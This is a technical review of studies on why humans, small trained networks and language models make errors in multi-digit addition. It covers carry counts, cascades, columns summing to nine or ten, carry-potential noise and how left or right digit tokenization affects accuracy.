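Cho and colleagues chose binary numbers so that familiarity with decimal sums wouldn't affect the result. They gave every operand four digits and had the students fill in every digit of the answer, including leading zeros, so that the answer's length wouldn't affect the response time. They kept only the times for correct answers.

Mean response time rose with each additional carry, from zero to four. Carry count accounted for 32% of the variance in the students' mean times. The evidence was weakest for the increase from three carries to four (p = 0.040).

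This is good evidence that sums with more carries take people longer. It is weaker evidence that the carry count itself is responsible, because binary numbers are full of cascades. In binary, a column passes a carry on when its digits are 0 and 1, which happens in two of the four possible pairs, compared with one pair in ten in decimal. Counting through all 256 sums of two four-digit binary numbers gives these shares:

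| Carry count | Sums with a cascade |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 4 | 96% |

The only sum with four carries and no cascade is 1111 + 1111. Cascades therefore became more common as the carry count rose from one to four, and the slower responses may partly reflect the effort of following a carry through several columns. Cascades can't explain the increase in response time from zero carries to one, because no sum with fewer than two carries has a cascade.

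Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern in small recurrent networks, which repeatedly update their answer until every digit passes a confidence threshold. They trained 300 networks in each of nine configurations until they got all 256 sums right. The number of updates needed rose with the carry count in all nine configurations, although in one the difference between some carry counts was not clear.

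Neither result is much evidence about error rates in a language model. The students and the recurrent networks could spend longer on a difficult sum. A language model asked for the answer alone has one forward pass per token, however many carries the sum has. Extra work that takes a person another second could cause the model to make a mistake, or it could easily fit within the pass.

### Networks trained from scratch

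Jelassi and colleagues trained encoder networks on sums of numbers with up to five digits. These networks produce all the digits of an answer at once. To analyze carries, they used a network that got 57% of 20-digit sums right.

They report that almost all failures involved at least three carries and at least two in a row. Nearly all random 20-digit sums meet both conditions. Only about 0.07% have fewer than three carries, and about 1.5% have no two carries in adjacent columns. A network that failed on sums chosen at random would show the same pattern, so the finding is not evidence of a threshold.

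Jelassi and colleagues also plot accuracy for each carry count, which is the right comparison, but they have very little data for low counts. If they drew these sums at random, like their other test problems, a set of 10,000 (their default size) would include about seven sums with fewer than three carries and about 145 with no two carries in a row. Only the second group is large enough to reveal a big difference in accuracy.

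Their other finding, that further carries made no difference, rests on almost the whole test set and is more informative. If every carry added an independent risk of error, and accuracy was 57% at ten carries, it would be about 71% at six carries and 46% at fourteen. Jelassi and colleagues saw no such decline. The network's mistakes also fell mainly in the first two digits of the answer, and usually only a few digits were wrong. Carries are about equally common at every position in a random sum, so their frequency doesn't explain why the mistakes were concentrated there.

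Long chains don't explain much of the failure either. The training numbers had at most five digits, so no chain in training was longer than five columns. But only about one in six random 20-digit sums has a longer chain, and the network failed on 43% of the sums. Cascades through five or more columns, which are longer than any in training, occur in fewer than one sum in 10,000.

In a separate experiment, Jelassi and colleagues removed carries by training networks to add each column and keep only the last digit, so that 99 and 35 give 24. Networks that label each token with its absolute position in the text still failed on longer numbers, while networks that use relative distances between tokens succeeded. Length therefore caused failures in the first kind of network even without carries. Shintani found much the same with tiny networks when he added leading zeros.

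### GPT-3.5 and the carry count

Singh and Strouse looked at carries because GPT-3.5 did much worse when the answer was longer than either operand, which happens only when the leading column carries. They generated 1,300 random problems, 100 for each possible combination of operand and answer lengths from seven to nine digits, and used commas to change how the model's tokenizer grouped the digits. They plotted accuracy against carry count for counts with at least 50 problems and found no clear trend with either grouping.

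The model made so few mistakes that a moderate trend would have been hard to see. With right grouping, it missed only 25 of the 1,300 problems. If the error rate tripled from 1% on sums with few carries to 3% on sums with many, the average number of errors in a group of 50 would rise only from 0.5 to 1.5.

Left grouping produced more errors to analyze, but Singh and Strouse excluded the 400 problems whose answers were longer than both operands, because the model missed 92% of them. This was reasonable, since token boundaries seem to cause most of those failures, but it also removed a group in which every problem has a carry out of the leading column. The model missed 56 of the remaining 900 problems.

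Counting carries by decimal column may also be wrong for GPT-3.5, which reads up to three digits as one token. A nine-digit number grouped from the right has three tokens, with two boundaries between them. Adding two random nine-digit numbers produces four or five carries on average, only one of which crosses a token boundary. If the model adds whole tokens, the other carries are part of sums like 302 + 529 = 831, which it may have memorized.

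With right grouping, 24 of the 25 mistakes were off by one in the last digit of an output token, where a carry from the next token would arrive. These could well be carry errors, even though the total number of carries didn't predict them.

As a rough estimate, if each three-digit token is treated as a single digit in base 1,000, Moj's formulas give a probability of 0.4995 that a token column carries by itself and 0.001 that it passes on a carry it receives. Cascades from token to token would then be about a hundred times rarer than cascades from digit to digit. In 4445 + 5555, such a model would pass a carry between tokens only once, so a test based on decimal cascades would overstate how far the carry has to travel.

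### Full-length chains in Olmo-3-7B

Dalton's experiment is the only one of the four that gives a language model carry patterns chosen in advance. At each of three lengths, the 128 problems consist of:

- 16 with no carry;
- 16 with one isolated carry;
- 16 in which a carry runs through every column;
- 16 *carry distractors*, which have digit patterns that suggest carrying but no long chain;
- 64 random problems, balanced by the number of columns that carry.

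At all three stages of training, accuracy was highest on the full-length chains and lowest on the distractors. Among problems of the same length, accuracy didn't fall steadily as the longest chain grew. Dalton concludes that neither carry count nor chain length fully orders the problems by difficulty.

That conclusion is sound for this set of problems, because a single clear reversal is enough to rule out a complete ordering. It doesn't show that long chains are easy in general. One of the four-digit problems, 9999 + 1, cascades through three columns, but a model has probably seen that sum many times. Dalton searched about 2.6 million records of Olmo's public post-training data and found only one of his four-digit test problems, 9999 + 1 = 10000, and none of the six-digit ones. The search didn't cover the much larger text from the first phase of training, where 999999 + 1 = 1000000 could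 easily appear.

Even an unfamiliar full-length cascade has a predictable answer. In 4738 + 5264, the units add up to 12 and every other column adds up to 9, so the answer is 10,002. The answer to any four-digit cascade that starts in the units column and runs through every column is between 10,000 and 10,008. A model that had only learned to write a 1 followed by zeros would get the last digit right in one case out of five, and it could get the other cases right by adding the units. The chain in 5678 + 6789 is just as long but has no such shortcut.

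The problems also repeat, with only 98 different equations among the 128 at each length. Random six-digit sums almost never coincide, so most of the 30 repeats at that length must come from the problems with set patterns. Two groups that each used one equation sixteen times would give exactly 64 + 16 + 16 + 1 + 1 = 98 different equations. This explanation is only a guess from the totals, but full-length chains like 9999 + 1 would be an obvious candidate for one of these groups.

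If the distractors were the other group, each model would have been tested on just three different distractor equations, one for each length. Getting two right and one wrong would give accuracy of about 67%, close to the 65.6–73.8% that Dalton measured. The low score might then be due more to one awkward equation than to distractors in general.

Even without repeats, each group has only 48 problems across the three lengths. Dalton posed each problem twice, once for a direct answer and once with written working, then pooled the results. If the 96 answers were independent, the standard error for an accuracy around 70% would be 4.7 percentage points, but two answers to the same problem aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The gap of more than 20 points between full-length chains and distractors is still too wide to attribute to random variation between answers, though it could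 come from the choice of equations.

Dalton also excluded answers that were still incomplete after 2,048 tokens. For the finished model, only 63 of the 128 six-digit problems had a complete answer under both prompts. If long carry chains or distractors made the model more likely to reach the limit without finishing, the accuracy figures would not show it.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because each test could detect different things. Cho and colleagues measured time, using sums in which carry count and cascades were closely linked. Singh and Strouse had too few errors to rule out a moderate effect of carry count. Jelassi and colleagues had plenty of errors but hardly any sums with very few carries, so their finding that carry count made little difference applies mainly to sums with several carries.

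Training probably accounts for another part. Jelassi and colleagues trained their networks only on random sums, and in random five-digit sums a cascade through four columns occurs about once in 22,000. A language model learns from text written by people, who like round numbers and often use sums such as 999 + 1 to explain carrying. The patterns that are rarest in random sums may therefore be among the most common in a language model's training data. A test that uses only the best-known long chains could make long chains look easy for a language model, but a network trained on random sums would not have the same advantage.

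None of these studies separates chain length from cascade length in a language model. A test could compare sums such as 5678 + 6789 and 4738 + 5264, which have the same digit count, carry count and longest chain. It would need enough sums of each kind that no single one could decide the result. If accuracy were equal on both kinds, the distance a carry travels would matter little. If accuracy were lower on cascading sums like the second, chain length as Dalton and Jelassi and colleagues define it would group easy problems with hard ones.

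The distractors may be the more important part of Dalton's result, if it holds up with more equations. Many such sums count as easy by both carry count and chain length. The sum 4444 + 5555 would fit his description, since it has no carries but every column is borderline, one short of carrying. To write the first digit correctly, a model has to determine that no carry comes from the right. That takes the same look-ahead as 4445 + 5555, which has four carries.

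## Columns that sum to nine or ten

Carry count and chain length describe the carries that occur in a sum. Three groups of researchers have instead studied how close a column comes to carrying, whether or not it does. All three find that models have trouble where columns add up to about 9 or 10, but they explain it differently and so disagree about which of those columns a model will get wrong.

### Looking one column ahead

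In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues propose that a model writing a digit uses only that digit's column and the next column to the right. With two operands, this is enough unless the next column has a raw sum of 9, in which case the model has to guess whether that column carries.

The rule applies to any number of operands k. Let t be the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, and let m be the largest carry that could enter that column, which is 9k/10 rounded down. The model estimates the carry out of that column as either t/10 or (t + m)/10, each rounded down, with equal probability. For 147 + 255, t is 9 and m is 1, so the two candidates are 0 and 1, and the model starts its answer with 3 instead of 4 half the time.

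To test this, Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 three-digit sums. These are the results for the hundreds digit in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small models that write one digit per token:

| Example | Raw sum of tens column | Carry into hundreds | Predicted | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 = 355 | 8 or less | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 236 + 125 = 361 | 8 or less | No | 100% | 100% | 99% |
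| 252 + 163 = 415 | 10 or more | Yes | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 246 + 155 = 401 | 9 | Yes | 50% | 77% | 81% |
| 256 + 142 = 398 | 9 | No | 50% | 71% | 86% |

Mistral's results are strong evidence against carry count as a measure of difficulty. Mistral got 29 out of 100 sums like 256 + 142 wrong, even though they have no carries. It made no mistakes in the hundreds digit of sums like 252 + 163, which do carry.

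Nearly all the wrong answers had a wrong first digit. In every set, the share of fully correct answers was within one percentage point of the share with a correct hundreds digit. A wrong first digit also affects the digits after it. In a revised version of the paper, Baeumel and colleagues note that a model that starts its answer to 246 + 155 with a 3 tends to write 391, which is closer to the correct sum, 401, than 301 is. If it starts its answer to 256 + 142 with a 4, it tends to write 400, where the correct sum is 398.

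But the models did much better than the predicted 50%, and a preference for carrying or not carrying can't explain this. A model that ignored the units and assumed a carry with probability q whenever the tens added up to 9 would score q on sums like 246 + 155 and 1 − q on sums like 256 + 142, so its two scores would add up to 100% whatever q was. Mistral's scores add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%. Unless the two sets differed in some other way that raised the scores, both models used some information from the units column.

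The revised paper calls the rule an upper bound on accuracy, which it puts at 97.4% for the first digit of a two-operand sum. That figure treats all 19 possible raw sums, from 0 to 18, as equally common. But 9 is the most common sum of two random digits, with a probability of 10%, so guessing in those cases would give 95%. Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8% without a worked example in the prompt and 99.2% with one, both above either figure. To reach 98.8%, it must have been right in at least about 88% of the cases where the tens digits added up to 9.

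The smaller Gemma-2-2B scored 92.2% and 94.6%. So it seems too strong to say, as Baeumel and colleagues do in the published abstract, that models are limited by one-digit lookahead regardless of size. The larger model may look further ahead, or just make better use of a faint signal from the units digit.

Llama-3-8B, which writes a three-digit answer as one token, got every sum right in both difficult sets. Baeumel and colleagues therefore gave it six-digit sums, which take two tokens. It did well when the hundreds column carried by itself, as in 111,721 + 111,435. When a carry from the tens passed through a hundreds column that added up to 9, as in 111,382 + 111,634, accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply. They did not include six-digit sums where the hundreds add up to 9 and no carry arrives, so the test can't show whether Llama was guessing or tended not to carry.

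### Adding more than two numbers

With more operands, the incoming carry can be larger, so more raw sums leave the outgoing carry undetermined. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens add up to 28. The carry into the hundreds is 2 if the carry from the units is 0 or 1, and 3 if it is 2 or 3. With four operands, the rule's output is a guess whenever the raw sum ends in 7, 8 or 9.

For random digits, every final digit of the raw sum is equally likely. With k operands, up to ten, the rule therefore has to guess in (k − 1)/10 of cases, and its expected accuracy is 1 − (k − 1)/20. Baeumel and colleagues again count every possible sum equally, which gives slightly higher figures. The table compares both predictions with measured accuracy when the prompt had no worked example:

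| Operands | First digit, predicted by Baeumel and colleagues | First digit, random digits | Whole answer, Mistral / Gemma | Units digit, Mistral / Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 93.4% / 96.5% | 95.4% / 98.0% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 64.9% / 66.4% | 78.9% / 75.3% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 41.7% / 37.6% | 64.0% / 58.3% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 20.4% / 15.1% | 49.4% / 39.9% |

Accuracy on the first digit reportedly follows the predicted curve fairly well, though the models fall below it when there are many operands. The rule therefore describes first-digit accuracy reasonably well, but it accounts for only part of the decline in accuracy on whole answers.

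The units column receives no carry, so a model needs no lookahead to get it right. But with four operands, Mistral and Gemma both got the units digit wrong more than a third of the time. Some of these errors may follow from a wrong hundreds digit, as when a model writes 400 for 398. But the hundreds digit was wrong less often, in 21% of Mistral's answers and 17% of Gemma's, so it can't account for all of them. These models seem to have trouble adding four digits in a column, even without an incoming carry.

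A model with one-digit lookahead could do better than guess the carry at random. With four operands, a raw sum of 27 reaches 30 only if the column to its right produces a carry of 3, which happens about 2% of the time. A model that always picked the more likely carry would get about 95% of first digits right, compared with 85% for random guessing. Accuracy above the predicted curve therefore wouldn't prove that a model looks more than one digit ahead.

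### Close-carry errors in long sums

The tests by Baeumel and colleagues used short sums and small models. Bie and colleagues found similar mistakes in larger models on two-number sums of up to 100 digits. They compare each wrong answer with the correct one from left to right, after padding the shorter of the two with zeros, and look at the first digit that differs. They call it a close-carry error in either of these cases:

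- the digit is too large by one, and the column to its right has a full sum of 9;
- the digit is too small by one, and the column to its right has a full sum of 10.

The correct answer to 11 + 19 is 30, and any answer from 20 to 29 counts as a close-carry error because the units add up to 10. No wrong answer to 199 + 199 can be a close-carry error, even though the correct answer, 398, contains a 9, because the middle column adds up to 19, including the carry.

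This test rarely picks up other kinds of mistakes. If the first wrong digit were random, it would be off by one in the required direction and next to the right kind of column only about 2% of the time. In most of the models, close-carry errors were far more common than other combinations of digit error and column sum.

Bie and colleagues also looked for misalignment errors, and report what share of each model's mistakes fit either pattern:

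| Model | Close-carry or misalignment errors | All other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 39.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 44.4% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close-carry errors, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's came from misaligning the operands. Across all models, 9,347 answers fit only the close-carry pattern, 8,081 fit only the misalignment pattern and 543 fit both. Columns that sum to nine or ten explain a large part of the failures, but the mix of errors varies too much between models for these columns to be a universal measure of difficulty.

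The share of borderline columns in random sums is easy to work out. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 9 add up to 8, 10 add up to 9 and 9 add up to 10. A column with a raw sum of 9 is always borderline. A raw sum of 8 becomes borderline if a carry arrives, and a raw sum of 10 is borderline if none does. If a carry arrives with probability c, the share of borderline columns is

0.10 + 0.09c + 0.09(1 − c) = 0.19

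The answer is 19% whatever the value of c, close to the figure of about 20% that Bie and colleagues give.

They then propose that a model fails at each borderline column independently with probability p and gets all other columns right. The probability of getting a sum with n borderline columns right is therefore (1 − p)^n, which is the compounding formula with borderline columns in place of digits.

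To test the formula, they selected sums with exactly 15 borderline columns, which are typically about 75 digits long. They excluded answers with other kinds of mistakes and chose p for each model to match its error rate on the remaining sums. They then counted how many borderline columns the model passed before its first close-carry error. Under the formula, the probability that the model passes exactly i of them and fails at the next is p(1 − p)^i.

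For example, if a model gets half of these sums right, p is about 4.5%. Its first error should come at the first borderline column in 4.5% of sums and at the fifteenth in 2.4%, because many sums will have had an error before the fifteenth.

The measured distribution was often close to the predicted one, especially for Gemma 3 27B. The fit was worse at the right-hand end, where several models failed at the last borderline column less often than predicted. Bie and colleagues connect this with generally higher accuracy on the lowest digits. Another possible reason is that the last borderline column never has another borderline column immediately to its right. Borderline columns that do are the hardest, because the model has to look further ahead.

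The test supports the idea that errors occur independently along a sum, but it doesn't show that the number of borderline columns matters more than length. To show that, we would need to test sums of the same length with different numbers of borderline columns. With p at 4.5%, a 75-digit sum should be correct 63% of the time if it has ten borderline columns and 40% of the time if it has twenty.

### Carry potential with noise

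In both of these accounts, a column is either risky or safe. *The Shape of Addition* replaces this division with a continuous scale, the carry potential. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the raw sums to the right of a column, starting with the nearest, its potential is

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

The paper proposes that a language model represents Φ only approximately, as Φ + ε, where ε is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The model rounds this value down to get the carry, so it gets the carry wrong when the noise pushes the value across a whole number.

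Let δ be the fractional part of Φ, and let Q(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is greater than z. Then

error probability = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

The first term covers missed carries and the second covers false ones. With σ = 0.05, the value the paper estimates for one model, the risk falls quickly with distance from a whole number:

| Distance from nearest whole number | Error probability |
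|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 42% |
| 0.05 | 16% |
| 0.10 | 2.3% |
| 0.20 | 0.003% |

Qwen3-4B was tested on 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. Each analysis stopped at the first wrong digit so that earlier mistakes couldn't affect later ones. Off-by-one errors were most common where Φ was close to 1 or 2 and rarest about halfway between. The predicted curve explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. The first and last digits of the answer followed different patterns.

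The estimated noise was also about 0.05 for Qwen3-8B on 12-digit numbers and 0.07 for Gemma-3-4B on 10-digit numbers, with R² around 0.7 for both. At one answer position in Qwen3-4B, 657 of 705 errors were off by one, as we would expect if most errors came from the carry.

The formula is less accurate at predicting the number of errors. Averaged over all values of Φ, the error rate is about 0.8σ per digit, or 4% for Qwen3-4B, where σ is 0.05. Ten digits of an eleven-digit answer depend on a carry, so Qwen3-4B should get about two thirds of the sums entirely right, but it got 28%. For Gemma-3-4B, the predicted figure is 56% and the measured one is 32%. The prediction for Qwen3-8B is much closer, at 61% compared with a measured 56%. For the two smaller models, the curve seems better at showing where carry errors cluster than at accounting for all the mistakes.

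One error that the paper prints comes from a sum of three 12-digit numbers:

651,507,672,825 + 369,229,089,834 + 294,552,136,401 = 1,315,288,899,060

The model answered 1,315,289,000,060. Its first wrong digit is the 9 in the millions column, which should be 8. The column to the right has a raw sum of 7 and a full sum of 8. The accounts differ on this error, though it is only one example. Under the one-digit lookahead rule, that column can't produce a carry, because with three operands the incoming carry is at most 2, which brings the sum to only 9. The close-carry test doesn't count this error either. The carry potential is 0.899, so the noise formula with σ = 0.05 gives a risk of about 2%.

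### What the accounts predict

For two-number sums, the close-carry definition corresponds to a carry potential between 0.9 and 1.1. The potential is between 0.9 and 1 if the column to the right has a full sum of 9, and at least 1 but less than 1.1 if the full sum is 10.

The table shows the risk, predicted from the operands alone, of a wrong carry into the thousands column for the four-digit sums and into the hundreds column for the three-digit sums. Here p is the fixed risk at each borderline column, and the noise figures use σ = 0.05.

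| Sum | Next column, raw / full sum | Carry potential | One-digit lookahead | Independent close carries | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4444 + 5555 = 9,999 | 9 / 9 | 0.999 | 50% | p | 49% |
| 4445 + 5555 = 10,000 | 9 / 10 | 1.000 | 50% | p | 50% |
| 5678 + 6789 = 12,467 | 13 / 14 | 1.467 | 0% | 0% | almost 0% |
| 251 + 140 = 391 | 9 / 9 | 0.91 | 50% | p | 4% |
| 261 + 140 = 401 | 10 / 10 | 1.01 | 0% | p | 42% |
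| 248 + 149 = 397 | 8 / 9 | 0.97 | 0% | p | 27% |

All three accounts predict that 5678 + 6789 is the easiest of the four-digit sums, although it has four carries and 4444 + 5555 has none. The three-digit sums distinguish the accounts better. One-digit lookahead predicts that 251 + 140 is much harder than 261 + 140, the noise formula predicts that it is much easier, and the independent model predicts that the two are equally hard.

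The five sets that Baeumel and colleagues tested provide some evidence on this. If the digits were otherwise random, about 20 of the 100 sums like 236 + 125 had a tens column with a raw sum of 8 and an incoming carry, and about 20 of those like 252 + 163 had one with a raw sum of 10 and no incoming carry. All of these columns were borderline by the definition Bie and colleagues use. Yet Mistral got every hundreds digit right in both sets, and Gemma made one mistake in each. For these models, a raw sum of 9 was clearly more likely to cause an error than a borderline raw sum of 8 or 10, so a single value of p doesn't work.

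The noise formula fits these results better than either alternative, even with σ = 0.05, a value borrowed from another model and a different task. On the same assumption about the digits, it then predicts 68% accuracy on sums like 246 + 155 and 76% on sums like 256 + 142, well above a coin toss. It also predicts about five errors across the two sets with 40 other borderline columns. With σ = 0.03, the predictions become 76%, 85% and about two errors, close to Gemma's 81%, 86% and two. However, σ = 0.03 was chosen to fit the data, and with 100 sums per set, each percentage is uncertain by about 4 points.

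The noise formula also explains Llama-3's difficulty with six-digit sums. The potential at the thousands column is 1.016 in 111,382 + 111,634, just past the threshold, compared with 1.156 in 111,721 + 111,435. A model that looked only one digit ahead would show the same drop in accuracy, so this result doesn't favour either explanation.

One-digit lookahead better explains why adding more numbers is harder. Each additional number adds 10 percentage points to the share of raw sums that leave the carry undetermined. In the noise account, the fractional part of Φ is spread evenly over random sums however many numbers there are, so the share of columns close to a threshold stays the same. The predicted error rate rises only if σ does. *The Shape of Addition* estimates σ at 0.05 for three numbers, 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five, which describes the growing difficulty but doesn't predict it.

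The position of the first error in long sums doesn't help distinguish the independent model from the noise account. If some borderline columns almost never go wrong, others go wrong about half the time, and the two kinds are randomly mixed, the number of borderline columns added correctly before the first error follows almost the same distribution as when every column has the average risk. A model with an average p of 4.5% could have a σ of about 0.011 and make nearly all its mistakes in the minority of borderline columns where the potential is within about 0.03 of the threshold.

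Sorting errors by the digits further to the right would separate the explanations more clearly. The tens add up to 9 in both 251 + 140 and 256 + 143, but the carry potentials at the hundreds column are 0.91 and 0.99. If a model ignores the units, it should get the first digit of both wrong equally often. If the errors come from noise in the carry potential, with σ = 0.05 the model should get the first digit wrong on about 4% of sums like 251 + 140 and 42% of sums like 256 + 143.

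## Grouping digits into tokens from the left or from the right

Carries and borderline columns are defined one decimal digit at a time, but many language models process numbers in tokens that can hold several digits. If a token holds up to three digits, the model has to determine which digits of the operand tokens contribute to each answer token. The difficulty depends on where the token boundaries fall.

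### Where the digits of an answer token come from

In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, left grouping gives the tokens these values:

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operand | 830 × 10,000 | 208 × 10 | 0 |
| Second operand | 352 × 10,000 | 945 × 10 | 6 |
| Answer | 118 × 100,000 | 315 × 100 | 36 |

The first tokens of the two operands add up to 1,182, and a carry from the second pair makes 1,183. The model has to write 118 and start its next token with the 3. The other two digits of that token, 1 and 5, come from 208 + 945 = 1,153, whose final 3 starts the third token. So each answer token after the first combines digits from two pairs of operand tokens. With right grouping, each answer token comes from a single pair, plus any carry.

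Changing one digit removes the problem. In 4302080 + 3529456 = 7831536, the answer has seven digits, like the operands, so left grouping splits all three numbers at the same places, into 430 | 208 | 0, 352 | 945 | 6 and 783 | 153 | 6. The model can add 208 and 945, write 153 and carry 1 into 430 + 352. The operands have as many digits as in the original sum, and the carries differ only in the leading column.

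Answers are longer than the operands in most random sums of two equally long numbers. Each leading digit can be anything from 1 to 9, which gives 81 pairs. Of these, 45 add up to 10 or more and always lengthen the answer. Another 8 add up to 9 and lengthen it only if a carry arrives, which happens about half the time. The share of longer answers is therefore

45/81 + ½ × 8/81 = 49/81 ≈ 60%

Right grouping guarantees that the last tokens of any two numbers have the same place value, as do the second-to-last tokens, and so on. But as *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) points out, the token 123 can stand for 123, 123,000 or 123,000,000, and only its position shows which.

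### Commas in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Singh and Strouse were the first to compare the two groupings systematically, using OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced. They tested 90 random addition problems, ten for each pairing of operand lengths. Operands had 7 to 9 digits, so each took up three tokens. Each prompt included eight solved examples in the same format before the problem.

OpenAI's interface accepts text but not tokens, so Singh and Strouse changed the grouping by adding commas. Because no token in the vocabulary contains both a digit and a comma, the tokenizer has to split 8,302,080 at its commas.

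| Model, March 2023 version | Without commas (left grouping) | With commas (right grouping) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4 | 84.4% | 98.9% |

GPT-3.5 went from 68 problems right to 88, and GPT-4 from 76 to 89. The standard error of the lower scores is about 4 or 5 percentage points, so gaps of 22 and 14 points are unlikely to be due to chance. With left grouping, GPT-3.5 scored 68.5% with one example in the prompt, and more examples helped a little but did not close the gap.

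Apart from their effect on grouping, commas could help because people usually write long numbers with them, so the format might be more familiar from training. To check this, Singh and Strouse replaced the commas with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs. GPT-3.5 did about as well on numbers like 8#302#080, which can't be common in ordinary text.

Commas also add tokens, and each extra token gives the model another forward pass that could help it compute the answer. Singh and Strouse tested this in two ways. They put separators at the left-grouping boundaries, as in 830,208,0, which gives exactly as many tokens as right grouping. They also left the numbers unchanged and added spaces around the plus and equals signs, which lengthened the prompt from 195 tokens to as many as 240, compared with 247 for right grouping. Neither change brought accuracy close to the right-grouping score.

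The separators at the left-grouping boundaries often made accuracy worse, and GPT-3.5 sometimes added zeros to the end of a number as if to correct it. This format is odd enough to cause errors itself, so it is not a clean control. The extra spaces avoid this problem, but they add tokens only around the numbers. Together, the two controls make extra computation an unlikely explanation.

### Longer answers and the fourth digit

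In the larger set of 1,300 problems that Singh and Strouse also used to study carries, nearly all the damage from left grouping was in sums whose answers are longer than both operands:

| Length of the answer | Problems | GPT-3.5 accuracy, left grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Same as at least one operand | 900 | 93.8% |
| Longer than both operands | 400 | 8.25% |

The carry that makes these answers longer can't by itself explain the 8.25% accuracy, because GPT-3.5 did far better on the same sums with right grouping. It made 25 mistakes there, and even if all of them had been on the longer answers, it would have got about 94% of those answers right.

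The accuracies in the table nearly reproduce GPT-3.5's original score. A third of the 90 problems had operands of equal length, and about 60% of those should have answers longer than either operand. The share falls to about 6% when the lengths differ by one digit, and below 1% when they differ by two. That makes about 21 longer answers in the whole set, so GPT-3.5 should get 74% of the problems right, and it got 75.6%.

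The size of the gap therefore depends on how the tester chooses the operands. Most addition tests use two numbers of the same length. Based on the same figures, GPT-3.5 would score only about 42% on such a test with left grouping.

Misalignment between the operands did much less harm. In 600 of the 900 problems where the answer was as long as the longer operand, the operands differed in length, so left grouping gave their tokens different place values. GPT-3.5 made 56 mistakes on the 900 problems, and even if all of them were among these 600, its error rate there would be only about 9%. It usually answered correctly as long as the answer's tokens lined up with those of the longer operand.

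On problems with longer answers, every wrong answer had the first three digits right and the fourth digit wrong, except for two replies that had the wrong length or no valid number. Singh and Strouse call this pattern surprising and do not explain what causes it.

One possible reason is that the model has to use the operands' first tokens twice. If the operands have the same length and the answer is longer, its fourth digit comes from the last digits of those tokens. In the example, the model uses 830 and 352 to write 118, then has to return to them for the 3 left over from 1,183. It may instead move on to the next pair of tokens and have no reliable way to find the missing digit.

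GPT-3.5 seems to have guessed that digit. Blind guessing among ten digits would get about 40 of the 400 problems right, give or take 6, and the model got 33. Singh and Strouse also measured its uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 when one token has all the probability and 2.3 when ten tokens are equally likely. The average was about 2.06 whether the answer was right or wrong. These values are lower bounds, because Singh and Strouse could see only the five most likely tokens. The model did choose digits close to the correct one somewhat more often than distant ones, so its guesses weren't completely blind.

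Most of the other mistakes look like missed or false carries between tokens, as they did with right grouping. With left grouping and matching lengths, 53 of the 56 errors were off by one, and 51 of those were in the last digit of an output token. In each off-by-one error, the correct token was the model's second choice, and the entropy was about 0.45, close to the 0.69 for two equally likely options. The entropy averaged about 0.03 on sums the model got right.

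So GPT-3.5 made two kinds of error. It occasionally output the wrong one of two neighbouring values at a token boundary, much as the accounts based on borderline columns would predict. It also got a digit wrong when the token boundaries of the answer didn't match those of the operands. Singh and Strouse found that the model favoured common tokens only slightly, with 56% of the errors under left grouping replacing the correct token with a more frequent one.

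### Later versions

Singh and Strouse repeated the test on later versions OpenAI released in 2023. The effect was just as strong in two updates of GPT-3.5. In GPT-4, it was much weaker in the June version than in the March one, then grew again in GPT-4 Turbo in November. Longer answers remained the main cause in both model families.

Singh and Strouse suggest that larger models are better at overcoming the effect of the grouping, and that GPT-4 Turbo did worse than GPT-4 because it was smaller. This explanation fits the results, but they had to assume the models' relative sizes. Training could also account for the differences between the versions.

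In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a newer open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without adding separators. They gave it the token sequence directly, so they could group the same ten-digit number from either end. On 1,000 additions and subtractions, accuracy rose from 36.5% with the model's usual left grouping to 70.2% with right grouping. The model had never been trained on numbers split this way, and they did not retrain it.

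This avoids the main weaknesses of the comma method because it changes neither the text nor the number of tokens. A ten-digit number takes four tokens in either direction, three with three digits each and one with a single digit. The standard error of each score is about 1.5 points, so the gain is far larger than chance would explain.

The result is harder to explain by matching boundaries. Zheng and colleagues report that models consistently write their usual tokens even after reading unusual ones. If Llama did so here, it read right-grouped operands and wrote left-grouped answers. In one of their examples, it would have read 8 | 492 | 079 | 913 and 4 | 877 | 278 | 482 and written 133 | 693 | 583 | 95, so the boundaries wouldn't match. They wouldn't match for a ten-digit answer either, although they would have if the operands had been grouped from the left as usual.

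GPT-3.5 behaved differently, in that the grouping of both the problem and the answer seems to have mattered. When Singh and Strouse gave it examples with right-grouped problems and left-grouped answers, it became less accurate the more closely it followed them. Giving right-grouped answers to left-grouped problems didn't bring the full benefit of right grouping, but the model was nearly as accurate as with right grouping throughout if it first rewrote the problem with right grouping.

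One possible explanation for Llama's result is that right grouping makes the operands easier to read, because each token then represents a number of ones, thousands, millions or billions. Zheng and colleagues cite this consistency as the advantage of right grouping. Llama may also have written out steps or inserted commas before giving its answer, which would have changed the output tokens.

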